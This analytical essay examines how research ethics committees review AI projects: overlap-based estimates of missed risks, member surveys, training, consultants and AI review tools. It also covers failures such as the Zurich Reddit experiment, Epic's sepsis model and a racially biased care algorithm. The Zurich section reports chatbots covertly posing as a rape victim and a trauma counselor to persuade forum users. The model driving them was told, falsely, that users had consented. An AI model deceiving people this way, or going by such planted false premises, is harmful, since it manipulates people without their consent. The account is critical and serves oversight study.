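Committee records leave out the risks that nobody raised, but when two people review the same projects separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate roughly how many risks both missed. Biologists count fish this way. They tag one catch, release it, and see how many of the next catch have tags. Suppose one reviewer notes 10 real risks and another notes 8, with 4 on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, or 40%. If her 8 are also 40% of all the risks, there are 20 in total. Together they found 14, so they missed about 6.

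Stanford assigns at least two panelists to each proposal, so it could try this with its existing files. It would first have to discard false alarms, such as the question about sea level, because they would inflate the total. Stanford also deliberately pairs reviewers from different fields. Their findings may overlap less, which would make the number of missed risks look too high.

A bigger problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Some risks are hard for everyone to see, and reviewers who read the same document all lack the information it leaves out. If a hundred people had read the 2019 briefing on the violence tool and compared their lists of risks, probably none of the lists would have included the coding error.

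## What committee members say they lack, and whether training or consultants supply it

Committee records show which risks members raised, but not why they overlooked others. When researchers have asked them, members have usually said they know too little about AI. If they are right, training or expert help should let them catch more risks, at least when the submission contains enough information to reveal them.

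### What members say

Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge needs of research ethics committees for the integration of ethics*, ran an online survey across Europe in November and December 2022. They received 261 usable responses, 147 of them from members of research ethics committees. About half of the respondents had expertise in the social sciences, humanities or arts, and nearly as many in medicine or health.

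Survey respondents rated the need for ethics training on each of a list of new technologies, from 1 to 5. They also chose how detailed the training should be. The largest group, 111 respondents (43%), chose training on a technology's use in a broad area, such as AI in healthcare. Only 23 chose training on a specific technique, such as machine learning.

This preference makes sense for people who review many kinds of research. But a member who has learned that medical AI can be biased may still mistake a test on "held-out scans" for external validation.

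The survey measured demand for training and didn't test whether anyone could find a flaw in an application. Stahl and colleagues, who belonged to a project that supports ethics committees, circulated it through their own networks and social media, so the response rate is unknown. People already worried about new technology may have been more likely to reply. The survey also closed a month after ChatGPT's release, probably before most committees had seen a study that used such a chatbot.

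Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 15 members and 10 administrative staff from 10 ethics committees in Tanzania between October 2023 and June 2024. One of the 15 members was an information technologist, and most of the others were doctors, lawyers or pharmacists. The head of one committee's office said staff could make sure forms were complete, "but assessing algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our current capacity". Another said it was nearly impossible to monitor AI studies after approval.

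Some of the problems had little to do with knowledge of AI, and a course on machine learning would not fix them. Committees had too few reviewers and depended on submission fees, and one office sometimes misplaced files because its database couldn't handle complex studies. Haule and colleagues adapted their questions from a toolkit for assessing what committees need, so participants may have been more willing to describe shortages than strengths.

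Similar research has come from Uganda, in *Ethical review of AI health research* (2025), and from Nigeria, where Olawade, David-Olawade and colleagues analyzed committee members' views in *Ethical oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Nigerian Healthcare*. All three studies are qualitative, so they can identify kinds of difficulty but not how common each one is.

*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop at the University of Oxford in March 2024 for ethics committee members and for researchers in fields from computer science to law. The organizers asked what worked and what didn't in the ethics review of AI research, and what might improve it. Four committee members and four researchers prepared answers in advance.

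Workshop participants generally agreed that the existing principles and committees were a good basis for reviewing AI. Some feared that committees would be too strict because the technology was new. For example, they thought a project using AI to turn research findings into art might not need a full review. The workshop's recommendations included a specialist advisory panel, training for committee members and a register of AI studies. When the paper appeared, Oxford was setting up the panel and the register and was still considering the training.

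Researchers who need a committee's approval have a reason to prefer a light review, and the workshop didn't examine whether past reviews had missed anything. Oxford also has many AI specialists to consult, whereas in Tanzania applications pile up when outside reviewers are unavailable.

A common criticism is that committees focus on consent and privacy and pay too little attention to whether a system works. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) draws this conclusion from a review of 28 papers published between 2016 and 2021. It also reports that committees may lack the expertise to assess safety and have no appropriate process for judging whether an AI system is valid and effective.

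The diagnosis fits WHO's case of the voice recordings, in which the committee asked good questions about data but few about whether the tool would detect depression. However, the evidence is weaker than the count of 28 papers suggests, because the review included commentaries and editorials. Its claims that committees pay too much attention to consent and privacy rest mainly on one paper, which reports researchers' accounts of dealing with committees.

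### Why self-ratings are a poor guide

Members can't report a risk they never noticed, and those who know least about AI may not realize how much a questionnaire answer leaves out. Coast IRB approved a fictitious device despite its confidence in its members' professional standing. Members may also overestimate how much technical knowledge they need, because some useful questions require no knowledge of algorithms.

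Knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will spot a problem either. Most of the engineers in Boyd's experiment who hadn't raised an ethical problem could name one as soon as she asked. To find out how well committee members' self-ratings predict whether they spot problems, researchers would have to give them a flawed application and compare what each member found with how competent that member felt.

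*Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, a survey of US IRB chairs, found that 27 (21%) of the 130 boards that reviewed neurological trials had no member with expertise in neurological diseases. This suggests that it is fairly common for IRBs to review research outside their members' expertise. There appears to be no comparable count for AI, but the share of boards without an expert is probably higher, because medical schools employ many more neurologists than machine-learning researchers.

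### WHO's account of the expertise gap

WHO thinks committees may lack knowledge of AI methods and the new risks those methods create. It expects committees at universities that invest heavily in AI to be better placed than government committees in places with little AI research. Technology companies and data scientists, many of them new to health research, may also describe their projects in ways that committees aren't used to.

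Training may not be available, and committees often have no money for outside experts. Many members are volunteers, and even those with the right expertise may not have time to review an application properly. According to WHO, this can turn review into box-ticking. A machine-learning specialist with 20 minutes for each application may do little more than confirm that the developer has answered every question.

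WHO also observes that committees depend on what researchers disclose. If researchers don't reveal a model's error rate, its training data or any known security problems, a committee may be unable to oversee the study effectively, even if its members understand AI.

WHO's proposals include more money and staff for committees, training, members familiar with AI ethics, and cooperation between committees. Countries with little AI research could set up one national committee for it or share a regional one. WHO also suggests that committees ask researchers for an assessment of their data, including the results of any tests for bias. The word "any" weakens this considerably, because a developer who ran no tests could comply without submitting figures.

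This account draws on earlier literature and the judgement of an expert group, not on a new survey. It gives no estimate of how many committees lack expertise or how much time members spend on an application. Its point about time still matters when choosing a remedy, because training and consultants both take up more of members' time.

### Training

The most detailed recent training program comes from Prégent and Grinbaum, who built it around the checklist they deliberately left incomplete. Each three-hour session begins with half an hour of theory. Groups of up to seven people then spend 90 minutes on a fictional project and compare their conclusions with those of other groups.

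Committee members play the part of reviewers. One of their projects is NeverAlone, an AI companion for families with children, which raises concerns about emotional dependency and the reuse of data on behavior. The exercise has four steps:

1. Participants use the checklist to find the most serious issues.
2. They assign each issue to one of seven broad requirements from a European Commission expert group, such as privacy, fairness or technical robustness.
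3. They choose up to eight practical measures from a long list.
4. They look for conflicts between requirements. Audit logs, for instance, improve accountability but can threaten privacy.

Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions between April and October 2026. Three were for members of research ethics committees, with 62 participants altogether. Most of the other participants were engineering students.

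Participants in the early pilots readily raised concerns about a project but had trouble linking them to a requirement and then choosing a practical measure. Prégent and Grinbaum responded by making the second step explicit. Reviewers also tended to want everything fixed at once. They sometimes selected dozens of measures, and they struggled to judge which were feasible.

Difficulty matching a problem to the right requirement may not matter much in a real review. It makes little difference whether a committee files a 65% accuracy rate under fairness or robustness, provided that someone tells the developer to improve it. Difficulty proposing measures is more serious, because a committee that can't identify a workable change may approve the project as it is or refuse it altogether.

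Prégent and Grinbaum didn't measure what participants learned. No published study appears to have tested whether any training about AI changed what a committee caught in later reviews. A first test would be easy to run, because the trainers' notes for each exercise already list examples of the issues it contains. Trainers could give half the participants one project before the session and a different one afterwards, give the other half the same projects in reverse order, and count how many of the listed issues each person found. Testing whether the effect lasts into ordinary committee work would take longer.

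A study from Nepal shows why it is worth checking whether training works. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge* tested committee members before and after a general course on research ethics. After the course, 21.1% still didn't fully understand their duty to protect participants' confidentiality, and almost a quarter didn't know that they could review student theses and self-funded studies. Members also did worse after the course on whether minimal-risk research needs a committee's approval, though a confusing question or chance might explain the decline. But the test covered basic facts about the members' own work, and spotting what is missing from a technical application is harder than remembering a rule.

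Training also takes up volunteers' time. A three-hour session for a board of 15 takes 45 hours in total, and the board has to repeat it as members leave. *Reviewing the Ethics of AI in health and healthcare* (2024), from the EU-funded project irecs, recommends mandatory training for ethics reviewers. This would spread knowledge more evenly, but it might drive away some of the volunteers committees already struggle to find.

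The exercises also have participants judge a project as described. This is a sensible way to practise ethical reasoning, but it doesn't prepare them for a description that is wrong. A trained member may learn to ask how accurate a system is for each group, which could bring out a figure the developer had omitted. But asking wouldn't help if faulty code had produced the figure, as with the English police tool for predicting violence. Trainers could at least include a project whose written summary contradicts an attached table of results, to see which participants notice.

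### Consultants and specialist members

The US rule lets an IRB invite experts, but they cannot vote. Bruce Gordon, who chairs the IRBs at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, defends this arrangement in an article by Kusterbeck (2026), *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise*. He argues that a board with an expert on every topic would need 147 members. When he inspects boards for accrediting agencies, he asks how they would review a trial in pediatric neuro-ophthalmology and hopes they will say they would bring in a consultant.

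Gordon admits that finding a specialist to consult can be difficult. There may be only one in the area, and a small board that reviews 10 studies a year may not know whom to ask. He adds that boards often don't need an expert, because members can read up on a subject before the meeting and the ethical principles are the same for every study.

His example is easier than most AI projects in that everyone on a board can tell they know nothing about pediatric neuro-ophthalmology. A claim of "92% accurate" looks easy to understand, so the board may not realize that it needs help. A fixed rule about when to consult specialists would avoid this problem. The University of Washington's usual practice of consulting AI specialists after the exploratory stage comes close to such a rule.

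#### Permanent members and AI subcommittees

Committees can also appoint specialists permanently. In a draft, the Research Data Alliance (2024) recommends that committees reviewing AI research include technical developers and experts in health data. irecs proposes AI subcommittees within existing committees, or separate "digital ethics committees" of AI experts, other researchers and social scientists.

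A permanent specialist can see every application, so nobody else has to recognize that a project needs a specialist. A subcommittee can also learn from a series of similar cases, but it needs enough AI projects to justify it and enough experts to fill it. The subcommittee and the main committee could also miss a problem if each assumes that the other has covered it. In the voice study, for example, an AI subcommittee might have left the consent of teenage psychiatric patients to the main committee. The irecs proposal is based on a review of documents and discussions with experts, and it does not compare committees with and without a subcommittee.

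Cornell University has a cheaper arrangement that uses its own staff. Its chief information security officer and a liaison to its legal office regularly attend IRB meetings, according to the Report on Research Compliance (2024). Vanessa McCaffery, the IRB's administrator, called their attendance "really critical". A security officer is well placed to ask where a transcription tool sends recordings of participants.

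But neither attendee is there to judge whether a tumour detector works on older women. The legal office also has to protect the university, whose interests usually but not always match those of participants. McCaffery's opinion is useful because she sees the meetings, but she gave no example of a project the two attendees had changed.

#### Cost, conflicts and deference

Using consultants takes work even when they charge nothing. Committee staff in Tanzania have to find outside reviewers, coordinate with them and chase late replies. WHO's remark about missing budgets suggests that many committees rely on unpaid experts, who may have little reason to spend time checking someone else's statistics.

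When experts are scarce, conflicts of interest become hard to avoid. The people at a hospital who best understand its AI projects may be running them, collaborating on them or competing with them. Kerasidou and colleagues say that Oxford's advisory panel might include people from the workshop, some of whom submit AI projects for approval. A federal rule bars IRB members from reviewing projects in which they have an interest, but it doesn't mention consultants, so a board needs its own rule for them. Experts from another institution would often have fewer ties to the project, although rivals can have conflicts too.

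Other members may also defer to a committee's only expert. Prégent and Grinbaum noticed that beginners sometimes simply followed a more experienced person in their group. In an invented example, a committee's ordinary members would catch 30% of risks and an AI consultant would independently catch 60%, so together they would catch 72%. If the members stopped looking and relied on the consultant, the committee would catch 60%, which is still twice what the members would catch alone.

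Deferring to an expert does more harm when the question is outside his field. An engineer might catch only 20% of the risks involving consent, so a committee that left those risks to him would catch fewer than the 30% it caught on its own. Members could reduce this danger by writing down their questions before the expert speaks.

An incomplete application can mislead experts too. Donella Comeau, a neuroradiologist and vice chair of the IRB at Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, told a conference in December 2023 that IRBs often don't receive complete disclosures, partly because companies want to protect proprietary information. Her group evidently still had this problem, even with far more AI expertise nearby than most.

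A good consultant may notice a figure that looks too good to be true, but finding a plausible figure that is wrong would take an audit.

### AI tools for reviewing applications

Committees could also use AI to help with the review. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes language models tailored to individual IRBs. Developers would train each model further on research ethics literature and the board's own records, and let it look up local rules and past decisions. The model would check applications for missing information and contradictions, and compare them with earlier cases. People would still make the difficult judgements and the final decision.

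The least ambitious uses of a model are the most promising. Boards can use one to check every page of a long application for discrepancies, such as 20,000 scans in the study plan but 12,000 in the form. They could also use it to request accuracy figures by group from every developer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that boards often have no searchable record of their past decisions, and a tool that provided one would help even if its ethical advice were mediocre.

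However, if a board has spent years asking mainly about consent forms and privacy, a model trained on records of its questions will probably ask about the same things.

There are few published measurements of performance. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an early test in which four general-purpose language models each identified several ethical issues in all seven case studies but missed some key ones. WHO reports that Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan also found mixed results with four models. With suitable prompts, the models gave appropriate information about informed consent, but they did less well at identifying risks to participants, ways to reduce those risks, and whether a placebo group was suitable.

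Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these tests, so the results probably understate how much the tools could help a committee now. If the results still held, the tools would be strongest where committees already spend much of their effort and weakest where they need the most help. No published test appears to have given a current model applications for AI projects with known flaws, or to have measured whether committees catch more flaws with its help. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies.

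WHO thinks some committee members are probably already using commercial chatbots not designed for ethics review. It warns that such models can invent information and reveal confidential material, a particular concern in company-sponsored trials. Members may also rely on a model's judgement instead of their own, which WHO considers especially risky in poorer countries, where many committees are still building their skills. It adds that a model may not suit local languages and rules, and that committees could face legal trouble if they rely on one that misses a serious danger.

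A tailored model might reduce some of these problems, but poorer committees may not be able to afford one. Greater consistency, which supporters present as a benefit, also has a drawback. In the British exercises, committees that read the same application often raised different concerns. If they had all used one model, they would probably have agreed more, but they would also have been more likely to all overlook a risk that the model failed to identify.

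Applicants can use AI too, and WHO warns that they could use it to avoid wording that would raise a committee's suspicions. Products for writing IRB applications already exist, although many seem poor. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary assessment of 42 such products by Kwon and colleagues. Only four had been trained specifically for IRB purposes, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe what an IRB does, what research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

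An ordinary chatbot may already be good enough for the misuse WHO fears. A developer could paste in a frank paragraph about the 65% and ask for a more reassuring version that mentions only the 92%. The committee's own model might flag the missing figures by group and generate a request for them. If the developer then supplied false figures consistent with the rest of the application, there would be no contradiction for the model to detect.

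## Research and hospital cases in which problems came to light later

The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment is one of the best-known failures of AI research review. The ethics committee noticed the main problems, but the researchers went ahead without fixing them, so better-trained members would have made little difference. Two failures in American hospitals had other causes. One involved a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other involved an algorithm that chose patients for extra care.

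### The Zurich Reddit experiment

In April 2024, researchers asked the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization. One of the project's four studies would use chatbots in online forums, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to a university statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Members didn't need to understand language models to give this advice. But the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force. An American IRB could have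 refused the study or required the researchers to follow all three pieces of advice as a condition of approval.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, but the researchers did not tell its users or moderators that they were posting it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that their accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

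#### What changed after the review

In their announcement to the forum, archived as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators accuse the researchers of changing the experiment without going back to the committee. The committee had authorized arguments based on users' values, but the researchers switched to arguments tailored to each person, using a second language model to infer the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts.

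404 Media published the instructions for that second model. They included a statement that the users had given informed consent, so the model needn't worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, and any lay committee member who read the instructions could have seen that. If the moderators are right about when the design changed, the committee probably never had the chance to read them.

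The moderators also quote the researchers citing a rule that lets a team submit a group of studies before settling the details of each. The rule is convenient for a series of similar surveys but suits AI experiments badly, because a few new lines of instructions can turn a chatbot that discusses values into one that claims to be a rape survivor. WHO lists reviewing research too early as one reason the committees' way of working is unfit for AI. The Zurich committee gave its advice about seven months before the first comments appeared.

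#### What a committee could have asked

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said she would have asked whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge was worth giving up consent. She would also have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing after which participants could withdraw their data.

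The moderators thought a field experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's data. That method involves no deception, but it can't show how people respond in a live debate, so a committee might reasonably have accepted the case for a field experiment. The requirement to get permission would have stopped the experiment, since the moderators say they would have refused.

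Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A committee could make this easier to foresee by asking for 20 sample comments and a list of identities the accounts must never claim. Samples from April 2024 might still have looked harmless, so the committee would also have needed a binding rule requiring a new review whenever the instructions changed.

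#### How the university responded

The experiment came to light because the researchers wrote to the moderators about it in March 2025, quoting the committee's approval number. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users in late April. Reddit told Research Live that it had already identified most of the accounts, but its chief lawyer said the company hadn't known about the experiment. None of the published reports mentions the committee checking whether the researchers had followed its advice.

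At first the university formally warned the lead researcher but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The committee had no legal authority to stop publication. After the case became public, the university announced an investigation and said the committee would adopt a stricter process, including coordinating with online communities before experiments begin. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish.

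The university also disputed that the experiment was its responsibility. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). If so, even a binding decision might have been hard to enforce. But the researchers still quoted the approval number in March, much as the GAO's fictitious company used its federal assurance number to look credible. A university could prevent this by making approvals lapse when the applicant leaves.

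People disagree about how much harm the experiment did. The university called the risks minimal, while Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said the angry reaction on the forum was evidence of harm. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on the people who argued with the bots. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they can't trust that the others are human.

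*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI-written comments, raises the same concern, noting that research ethics rules emphasize individual consent although AI experiments in online communities can also harm the community. A questionnaire limited to participants' risks would miss this harm. The researchers would have avoided most of it if they had taken the Zurich committee's advice to follow the platform's rules.

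### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the electronic records supplier whose documents often lacked figures on fairness, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

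Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it generated alerts for 6,971 stays (18%).

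So 843 of the 6,971 alerts (12%) were right and 6,128 were false alarms. The model's overall accuracy of about 80% was as poor a guide as the English police tool's 92%, because a program that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time.

The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

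Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A warning is most useful for patients whom doctors have not treated promptly, but the model identified only 183 such patients, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

#### Epic's objection

An Epic spokesperson disputed the study's conclusions, arguing that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, which would produce more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than 67% of cases. The threshold does not affect the AUC.

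Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. A model can do well on Epic's test by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect have sepsis, but those warnings come too late to be much use.

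Epic also pointed to evidence that its model helped patients. In a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, use of the system was associated with a 4% fall in deaths among sepsis patients, though other changes could have caused the fall. A trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned patients to ordinary sepsis care or to the same care with the warning displayed. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the results were good enough to end the trial early, and she also credited MetroHealth's team-based way of working. Even a mediocre predictor may help when staff have the time and a clear procedure for responding, so a hospital needs to test how staff respond to the warnings as well as how accurate the predictions are.

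In April 2020, before the study appeared, the Michigan hospital paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The hospital's first COVID-19 patient had arrived a few weeks earlier, so the pandemic may have caused much of the increase in alerts.

#### Whether an ethics committee reviewed the model

No published account appears to describe an ethics committee reviewing the model before a hospital switched it on. Hospitals did not have to request a review because they were using the model in ordinary care, not research. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes the same situation at a health system that tried out software for writing clinical notes. The health system did not seek IRB approval because its rules exempt projects that only aim to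 improve local care. Lawyers and senior doctors oversaw the trial instead.

IRBs at four health systems and at Mass General Brigham approved studies of the newer version of the sepsis model and waived consent because the risk was minimal. These decisions were sensible, since the studies only analyzed records. But an IRB may review a study of a tool's errors without reviewing the decision to use the tool on patients.

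The health system at Michigan asked Singh to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning, and he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed. His hospital already had a license for the sepsis model, but no one had independently validated it. Some hospitals now require such validation. The AI committee at UW Health in Wisconsin includes validation on the hospital's own data among its principles, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*.

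A lay committee could have asked, "Who has tested this apart from Epic, and on patients like ours?" An honest answer would have given the committee good reason to wait, but not the 67% figure. To find that, a hospital had to run the model on its own records or in a silent trial, in which staff don't see the output.

#### The revised version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. On the same patients, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one 0.82 to 0.92.

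Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently tested the sepsis prediction model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, before the hospital group considered using it for care (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version of the model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

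| Evaluation | Version | AUC per hospital encounter | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version catches far more cases, but most of its alerts are still false alarms. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the 2021 study defined sepsis differently and each team chose its own threshold. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one health system and 37 in another to catch 60% of cases. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore get very different results.

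Even a correct figure can mislead. Tuttle and colleagues got their AUC of 0.86 by taking each patient's highest score, within the eight hours before sepsis for those who developed it and over the whole stay for those who didn't. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one instead of six. A vendor could truthfully put either AUC on a form, and a lay reviewer couldn't tell which kind it was.

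The model also performed worse for patients over 69 than the overall figure suggested. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 for this group, which had more than half of the sepsis cases. The model performed about equally well for men and women, so a committee using a form that covered only differences by sex would have missed the difference by age.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original, four years after the 2021 results were published. Some of these may have tested it on their own patients and found that it worked acceptably, since its performance varied between hospitals. But Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally.

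### The care-management algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

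The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Sick people usually cost more, and insurance claims record costs in detail, so this seems a reasonable choice. But cost also depends on whether people get care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and one sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't take time off work and costs $7,000. The algorithm would give priority to the first, although the second may need the help more.

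Care for Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients above the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

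The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so a developer could truthfully have written on a form that it ignored race. Accuracy figures by race would also have been reassuring, because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Asking for accuracy by group would reveal the tumour detector's 65%, but it wouldn't reveal that a system was accurately predicting the wrong thing.

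A lay reviewer who asked "What does it predict?" would have had a much better chance of finding the problem. The true answer fits on one line, and the obvious next question is whether everyone who needs care gets it. A committee member who had once put off treatment because of the price might think of that question sooner than an engineer would.

This chance is easy to overestimate in hindsight. Predicting cost was common in the industry, so many experienced people evidently found it acceptable. The answer would also have shown only a possible problem. To measure it, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients.

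The wording of the questions also matters. The Veterans Affairs form asks what recommendations a tool makes and how it reaches them. A developer could reply that it identifies high-risk patients by analyzing their claims, without saying what "high-risk" means. A form could prevent this by asking for the exact quantity the system learned to predict and how that might differ from what the hospital wants to know.

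The flaw was fairly easy to reduce once it was found. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut their measure of bias by 84%.

### Comparing the three failures

| Case | Known ethics review before use | How the problem surfaced | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit experiment | Non-binding advice on an early plan | The researchers told the moderators | Power to enforce the advice and review changes |
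| Sepsis model | None | Researchers tested it on local records | A local test before use |
| Care-management algorithm | None | Researchers compared scores with patients' health | Asking what it predicted |

A better questionnaire would have helped most with the care-management algorithm. It might have helped with the sepsis model too, because what each was built to predict was questionable. If Epic had answered that its model predicted billed cases of sepsis, dated from when a clinician acted, a lay member could have asked whether doctors would learn anything new from it.

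A longer form would have achieved little in the Reddit experiment unless the committee could also enforce its conditions. No ethics committee is known to have reviewed the two hospital tools, so enforcement powers would not have helped in those cases. A hospital's committee can catch such problems only if the hospital sends it the tools it buys.

These cases don't show how often committees fail, because they came to light only when someone had both the access and the motive to investigate. The Reddit comments were public, the sepsis model was used in hundreds of hospitals, and Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records to compare with the scores. A tumour detector that one hospital built for itself could be wrong about older women for years without anyone studying it.

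Successful reviews are also hard to see, because when a committee persuades a developer to drop a bad idea, there is usually no scandal to report and no harm to measure. These three cases could have become public whether committees catch 10% of risks or 90%. The two hospital cases are evidence of gaps in what committees see, but they don't show how well committees judge what they are sent.

A group of committees could get a fairer estimate by examining how every AI project they approved in one year performed two years later. They already have the list of projects, but they would have to get the results from the project teams, and the teams with the worst results would have the least reason to reply.

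## How review councils inside companies have worked

The Zurich committee spotted the main problems with the Reddit experiment but had no power to stop it. Many corporate review councils have the same weakness, because the company that creates a council also sets its powers. But corporate councils can see product plans, test results and sometimes code, which a hospital committee reading a vendor's form usually can't.

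### Five choices that decide what a council can do

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the options for a company that wants a council to reduce the risks from its AI. The paper draws on a handful of existing boards and doesn't test which designs work best. Five of the design choices it discusses largely determine whether a council can catch a risk.

A company's influence over its review council depends partly on who appoints the members. Axon, which makes police equipment, picked the first members of its council itself. Meta left this to a formation committee for its Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. If the council then chooses its own new members, the company will find it harder to influence. Schuett and colleagues add that a company shouldn't be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions.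 A company can also put pressure on a council by threatening to stop paying for it. Meta funds the Oversight Board's budget of $20 million a year through a trust that it pays several years in advance.

A company also has to decide what the council reviews. It can choose case by case, or commit to a review on certain occasions, such as the release of a new model. Without that commitment, managers who expect the council to object can avoid a review by not requesting one.

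An external council is a separate legal entity, so a company can agree by contract to follow its decisions, although it could still break the contract and pay the penalty. An internal council is part of the company, and Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make its decisions legally binding. Its influence depends on good relations with managers, who can disband it. When they wrote, the Oversight Board was the only council with binding power, and that power covered content moderation, not product launches.

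The information council members get depends heavily on whether they work for the company. Employees already have some information and can ask colleagues for more. Outsiders rely on public information and on what the company shares. The company may leave things out, delay them or bury them in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. Committees that rely on developers' reports about their own systems face the same problem.

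Finally, councils differ in whether they can publish their advice. Publication matters most when the advice isn't binding, because a public objection or a resignation in protest can embarrass a company into changing its decision.

External councils are more independent than internal ones, but they learn less about the company. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to give outsiders the power an external council would have.

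### Google and Axon

*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced Google's council on March 26, 2019. Google asked eight people to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias, according to Time. They were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Within a week, one had declined and Google employees had started a petition against another. On April 4, Google added a note to the announcement saying that the council couldn't work as intended and that the company was ending it.

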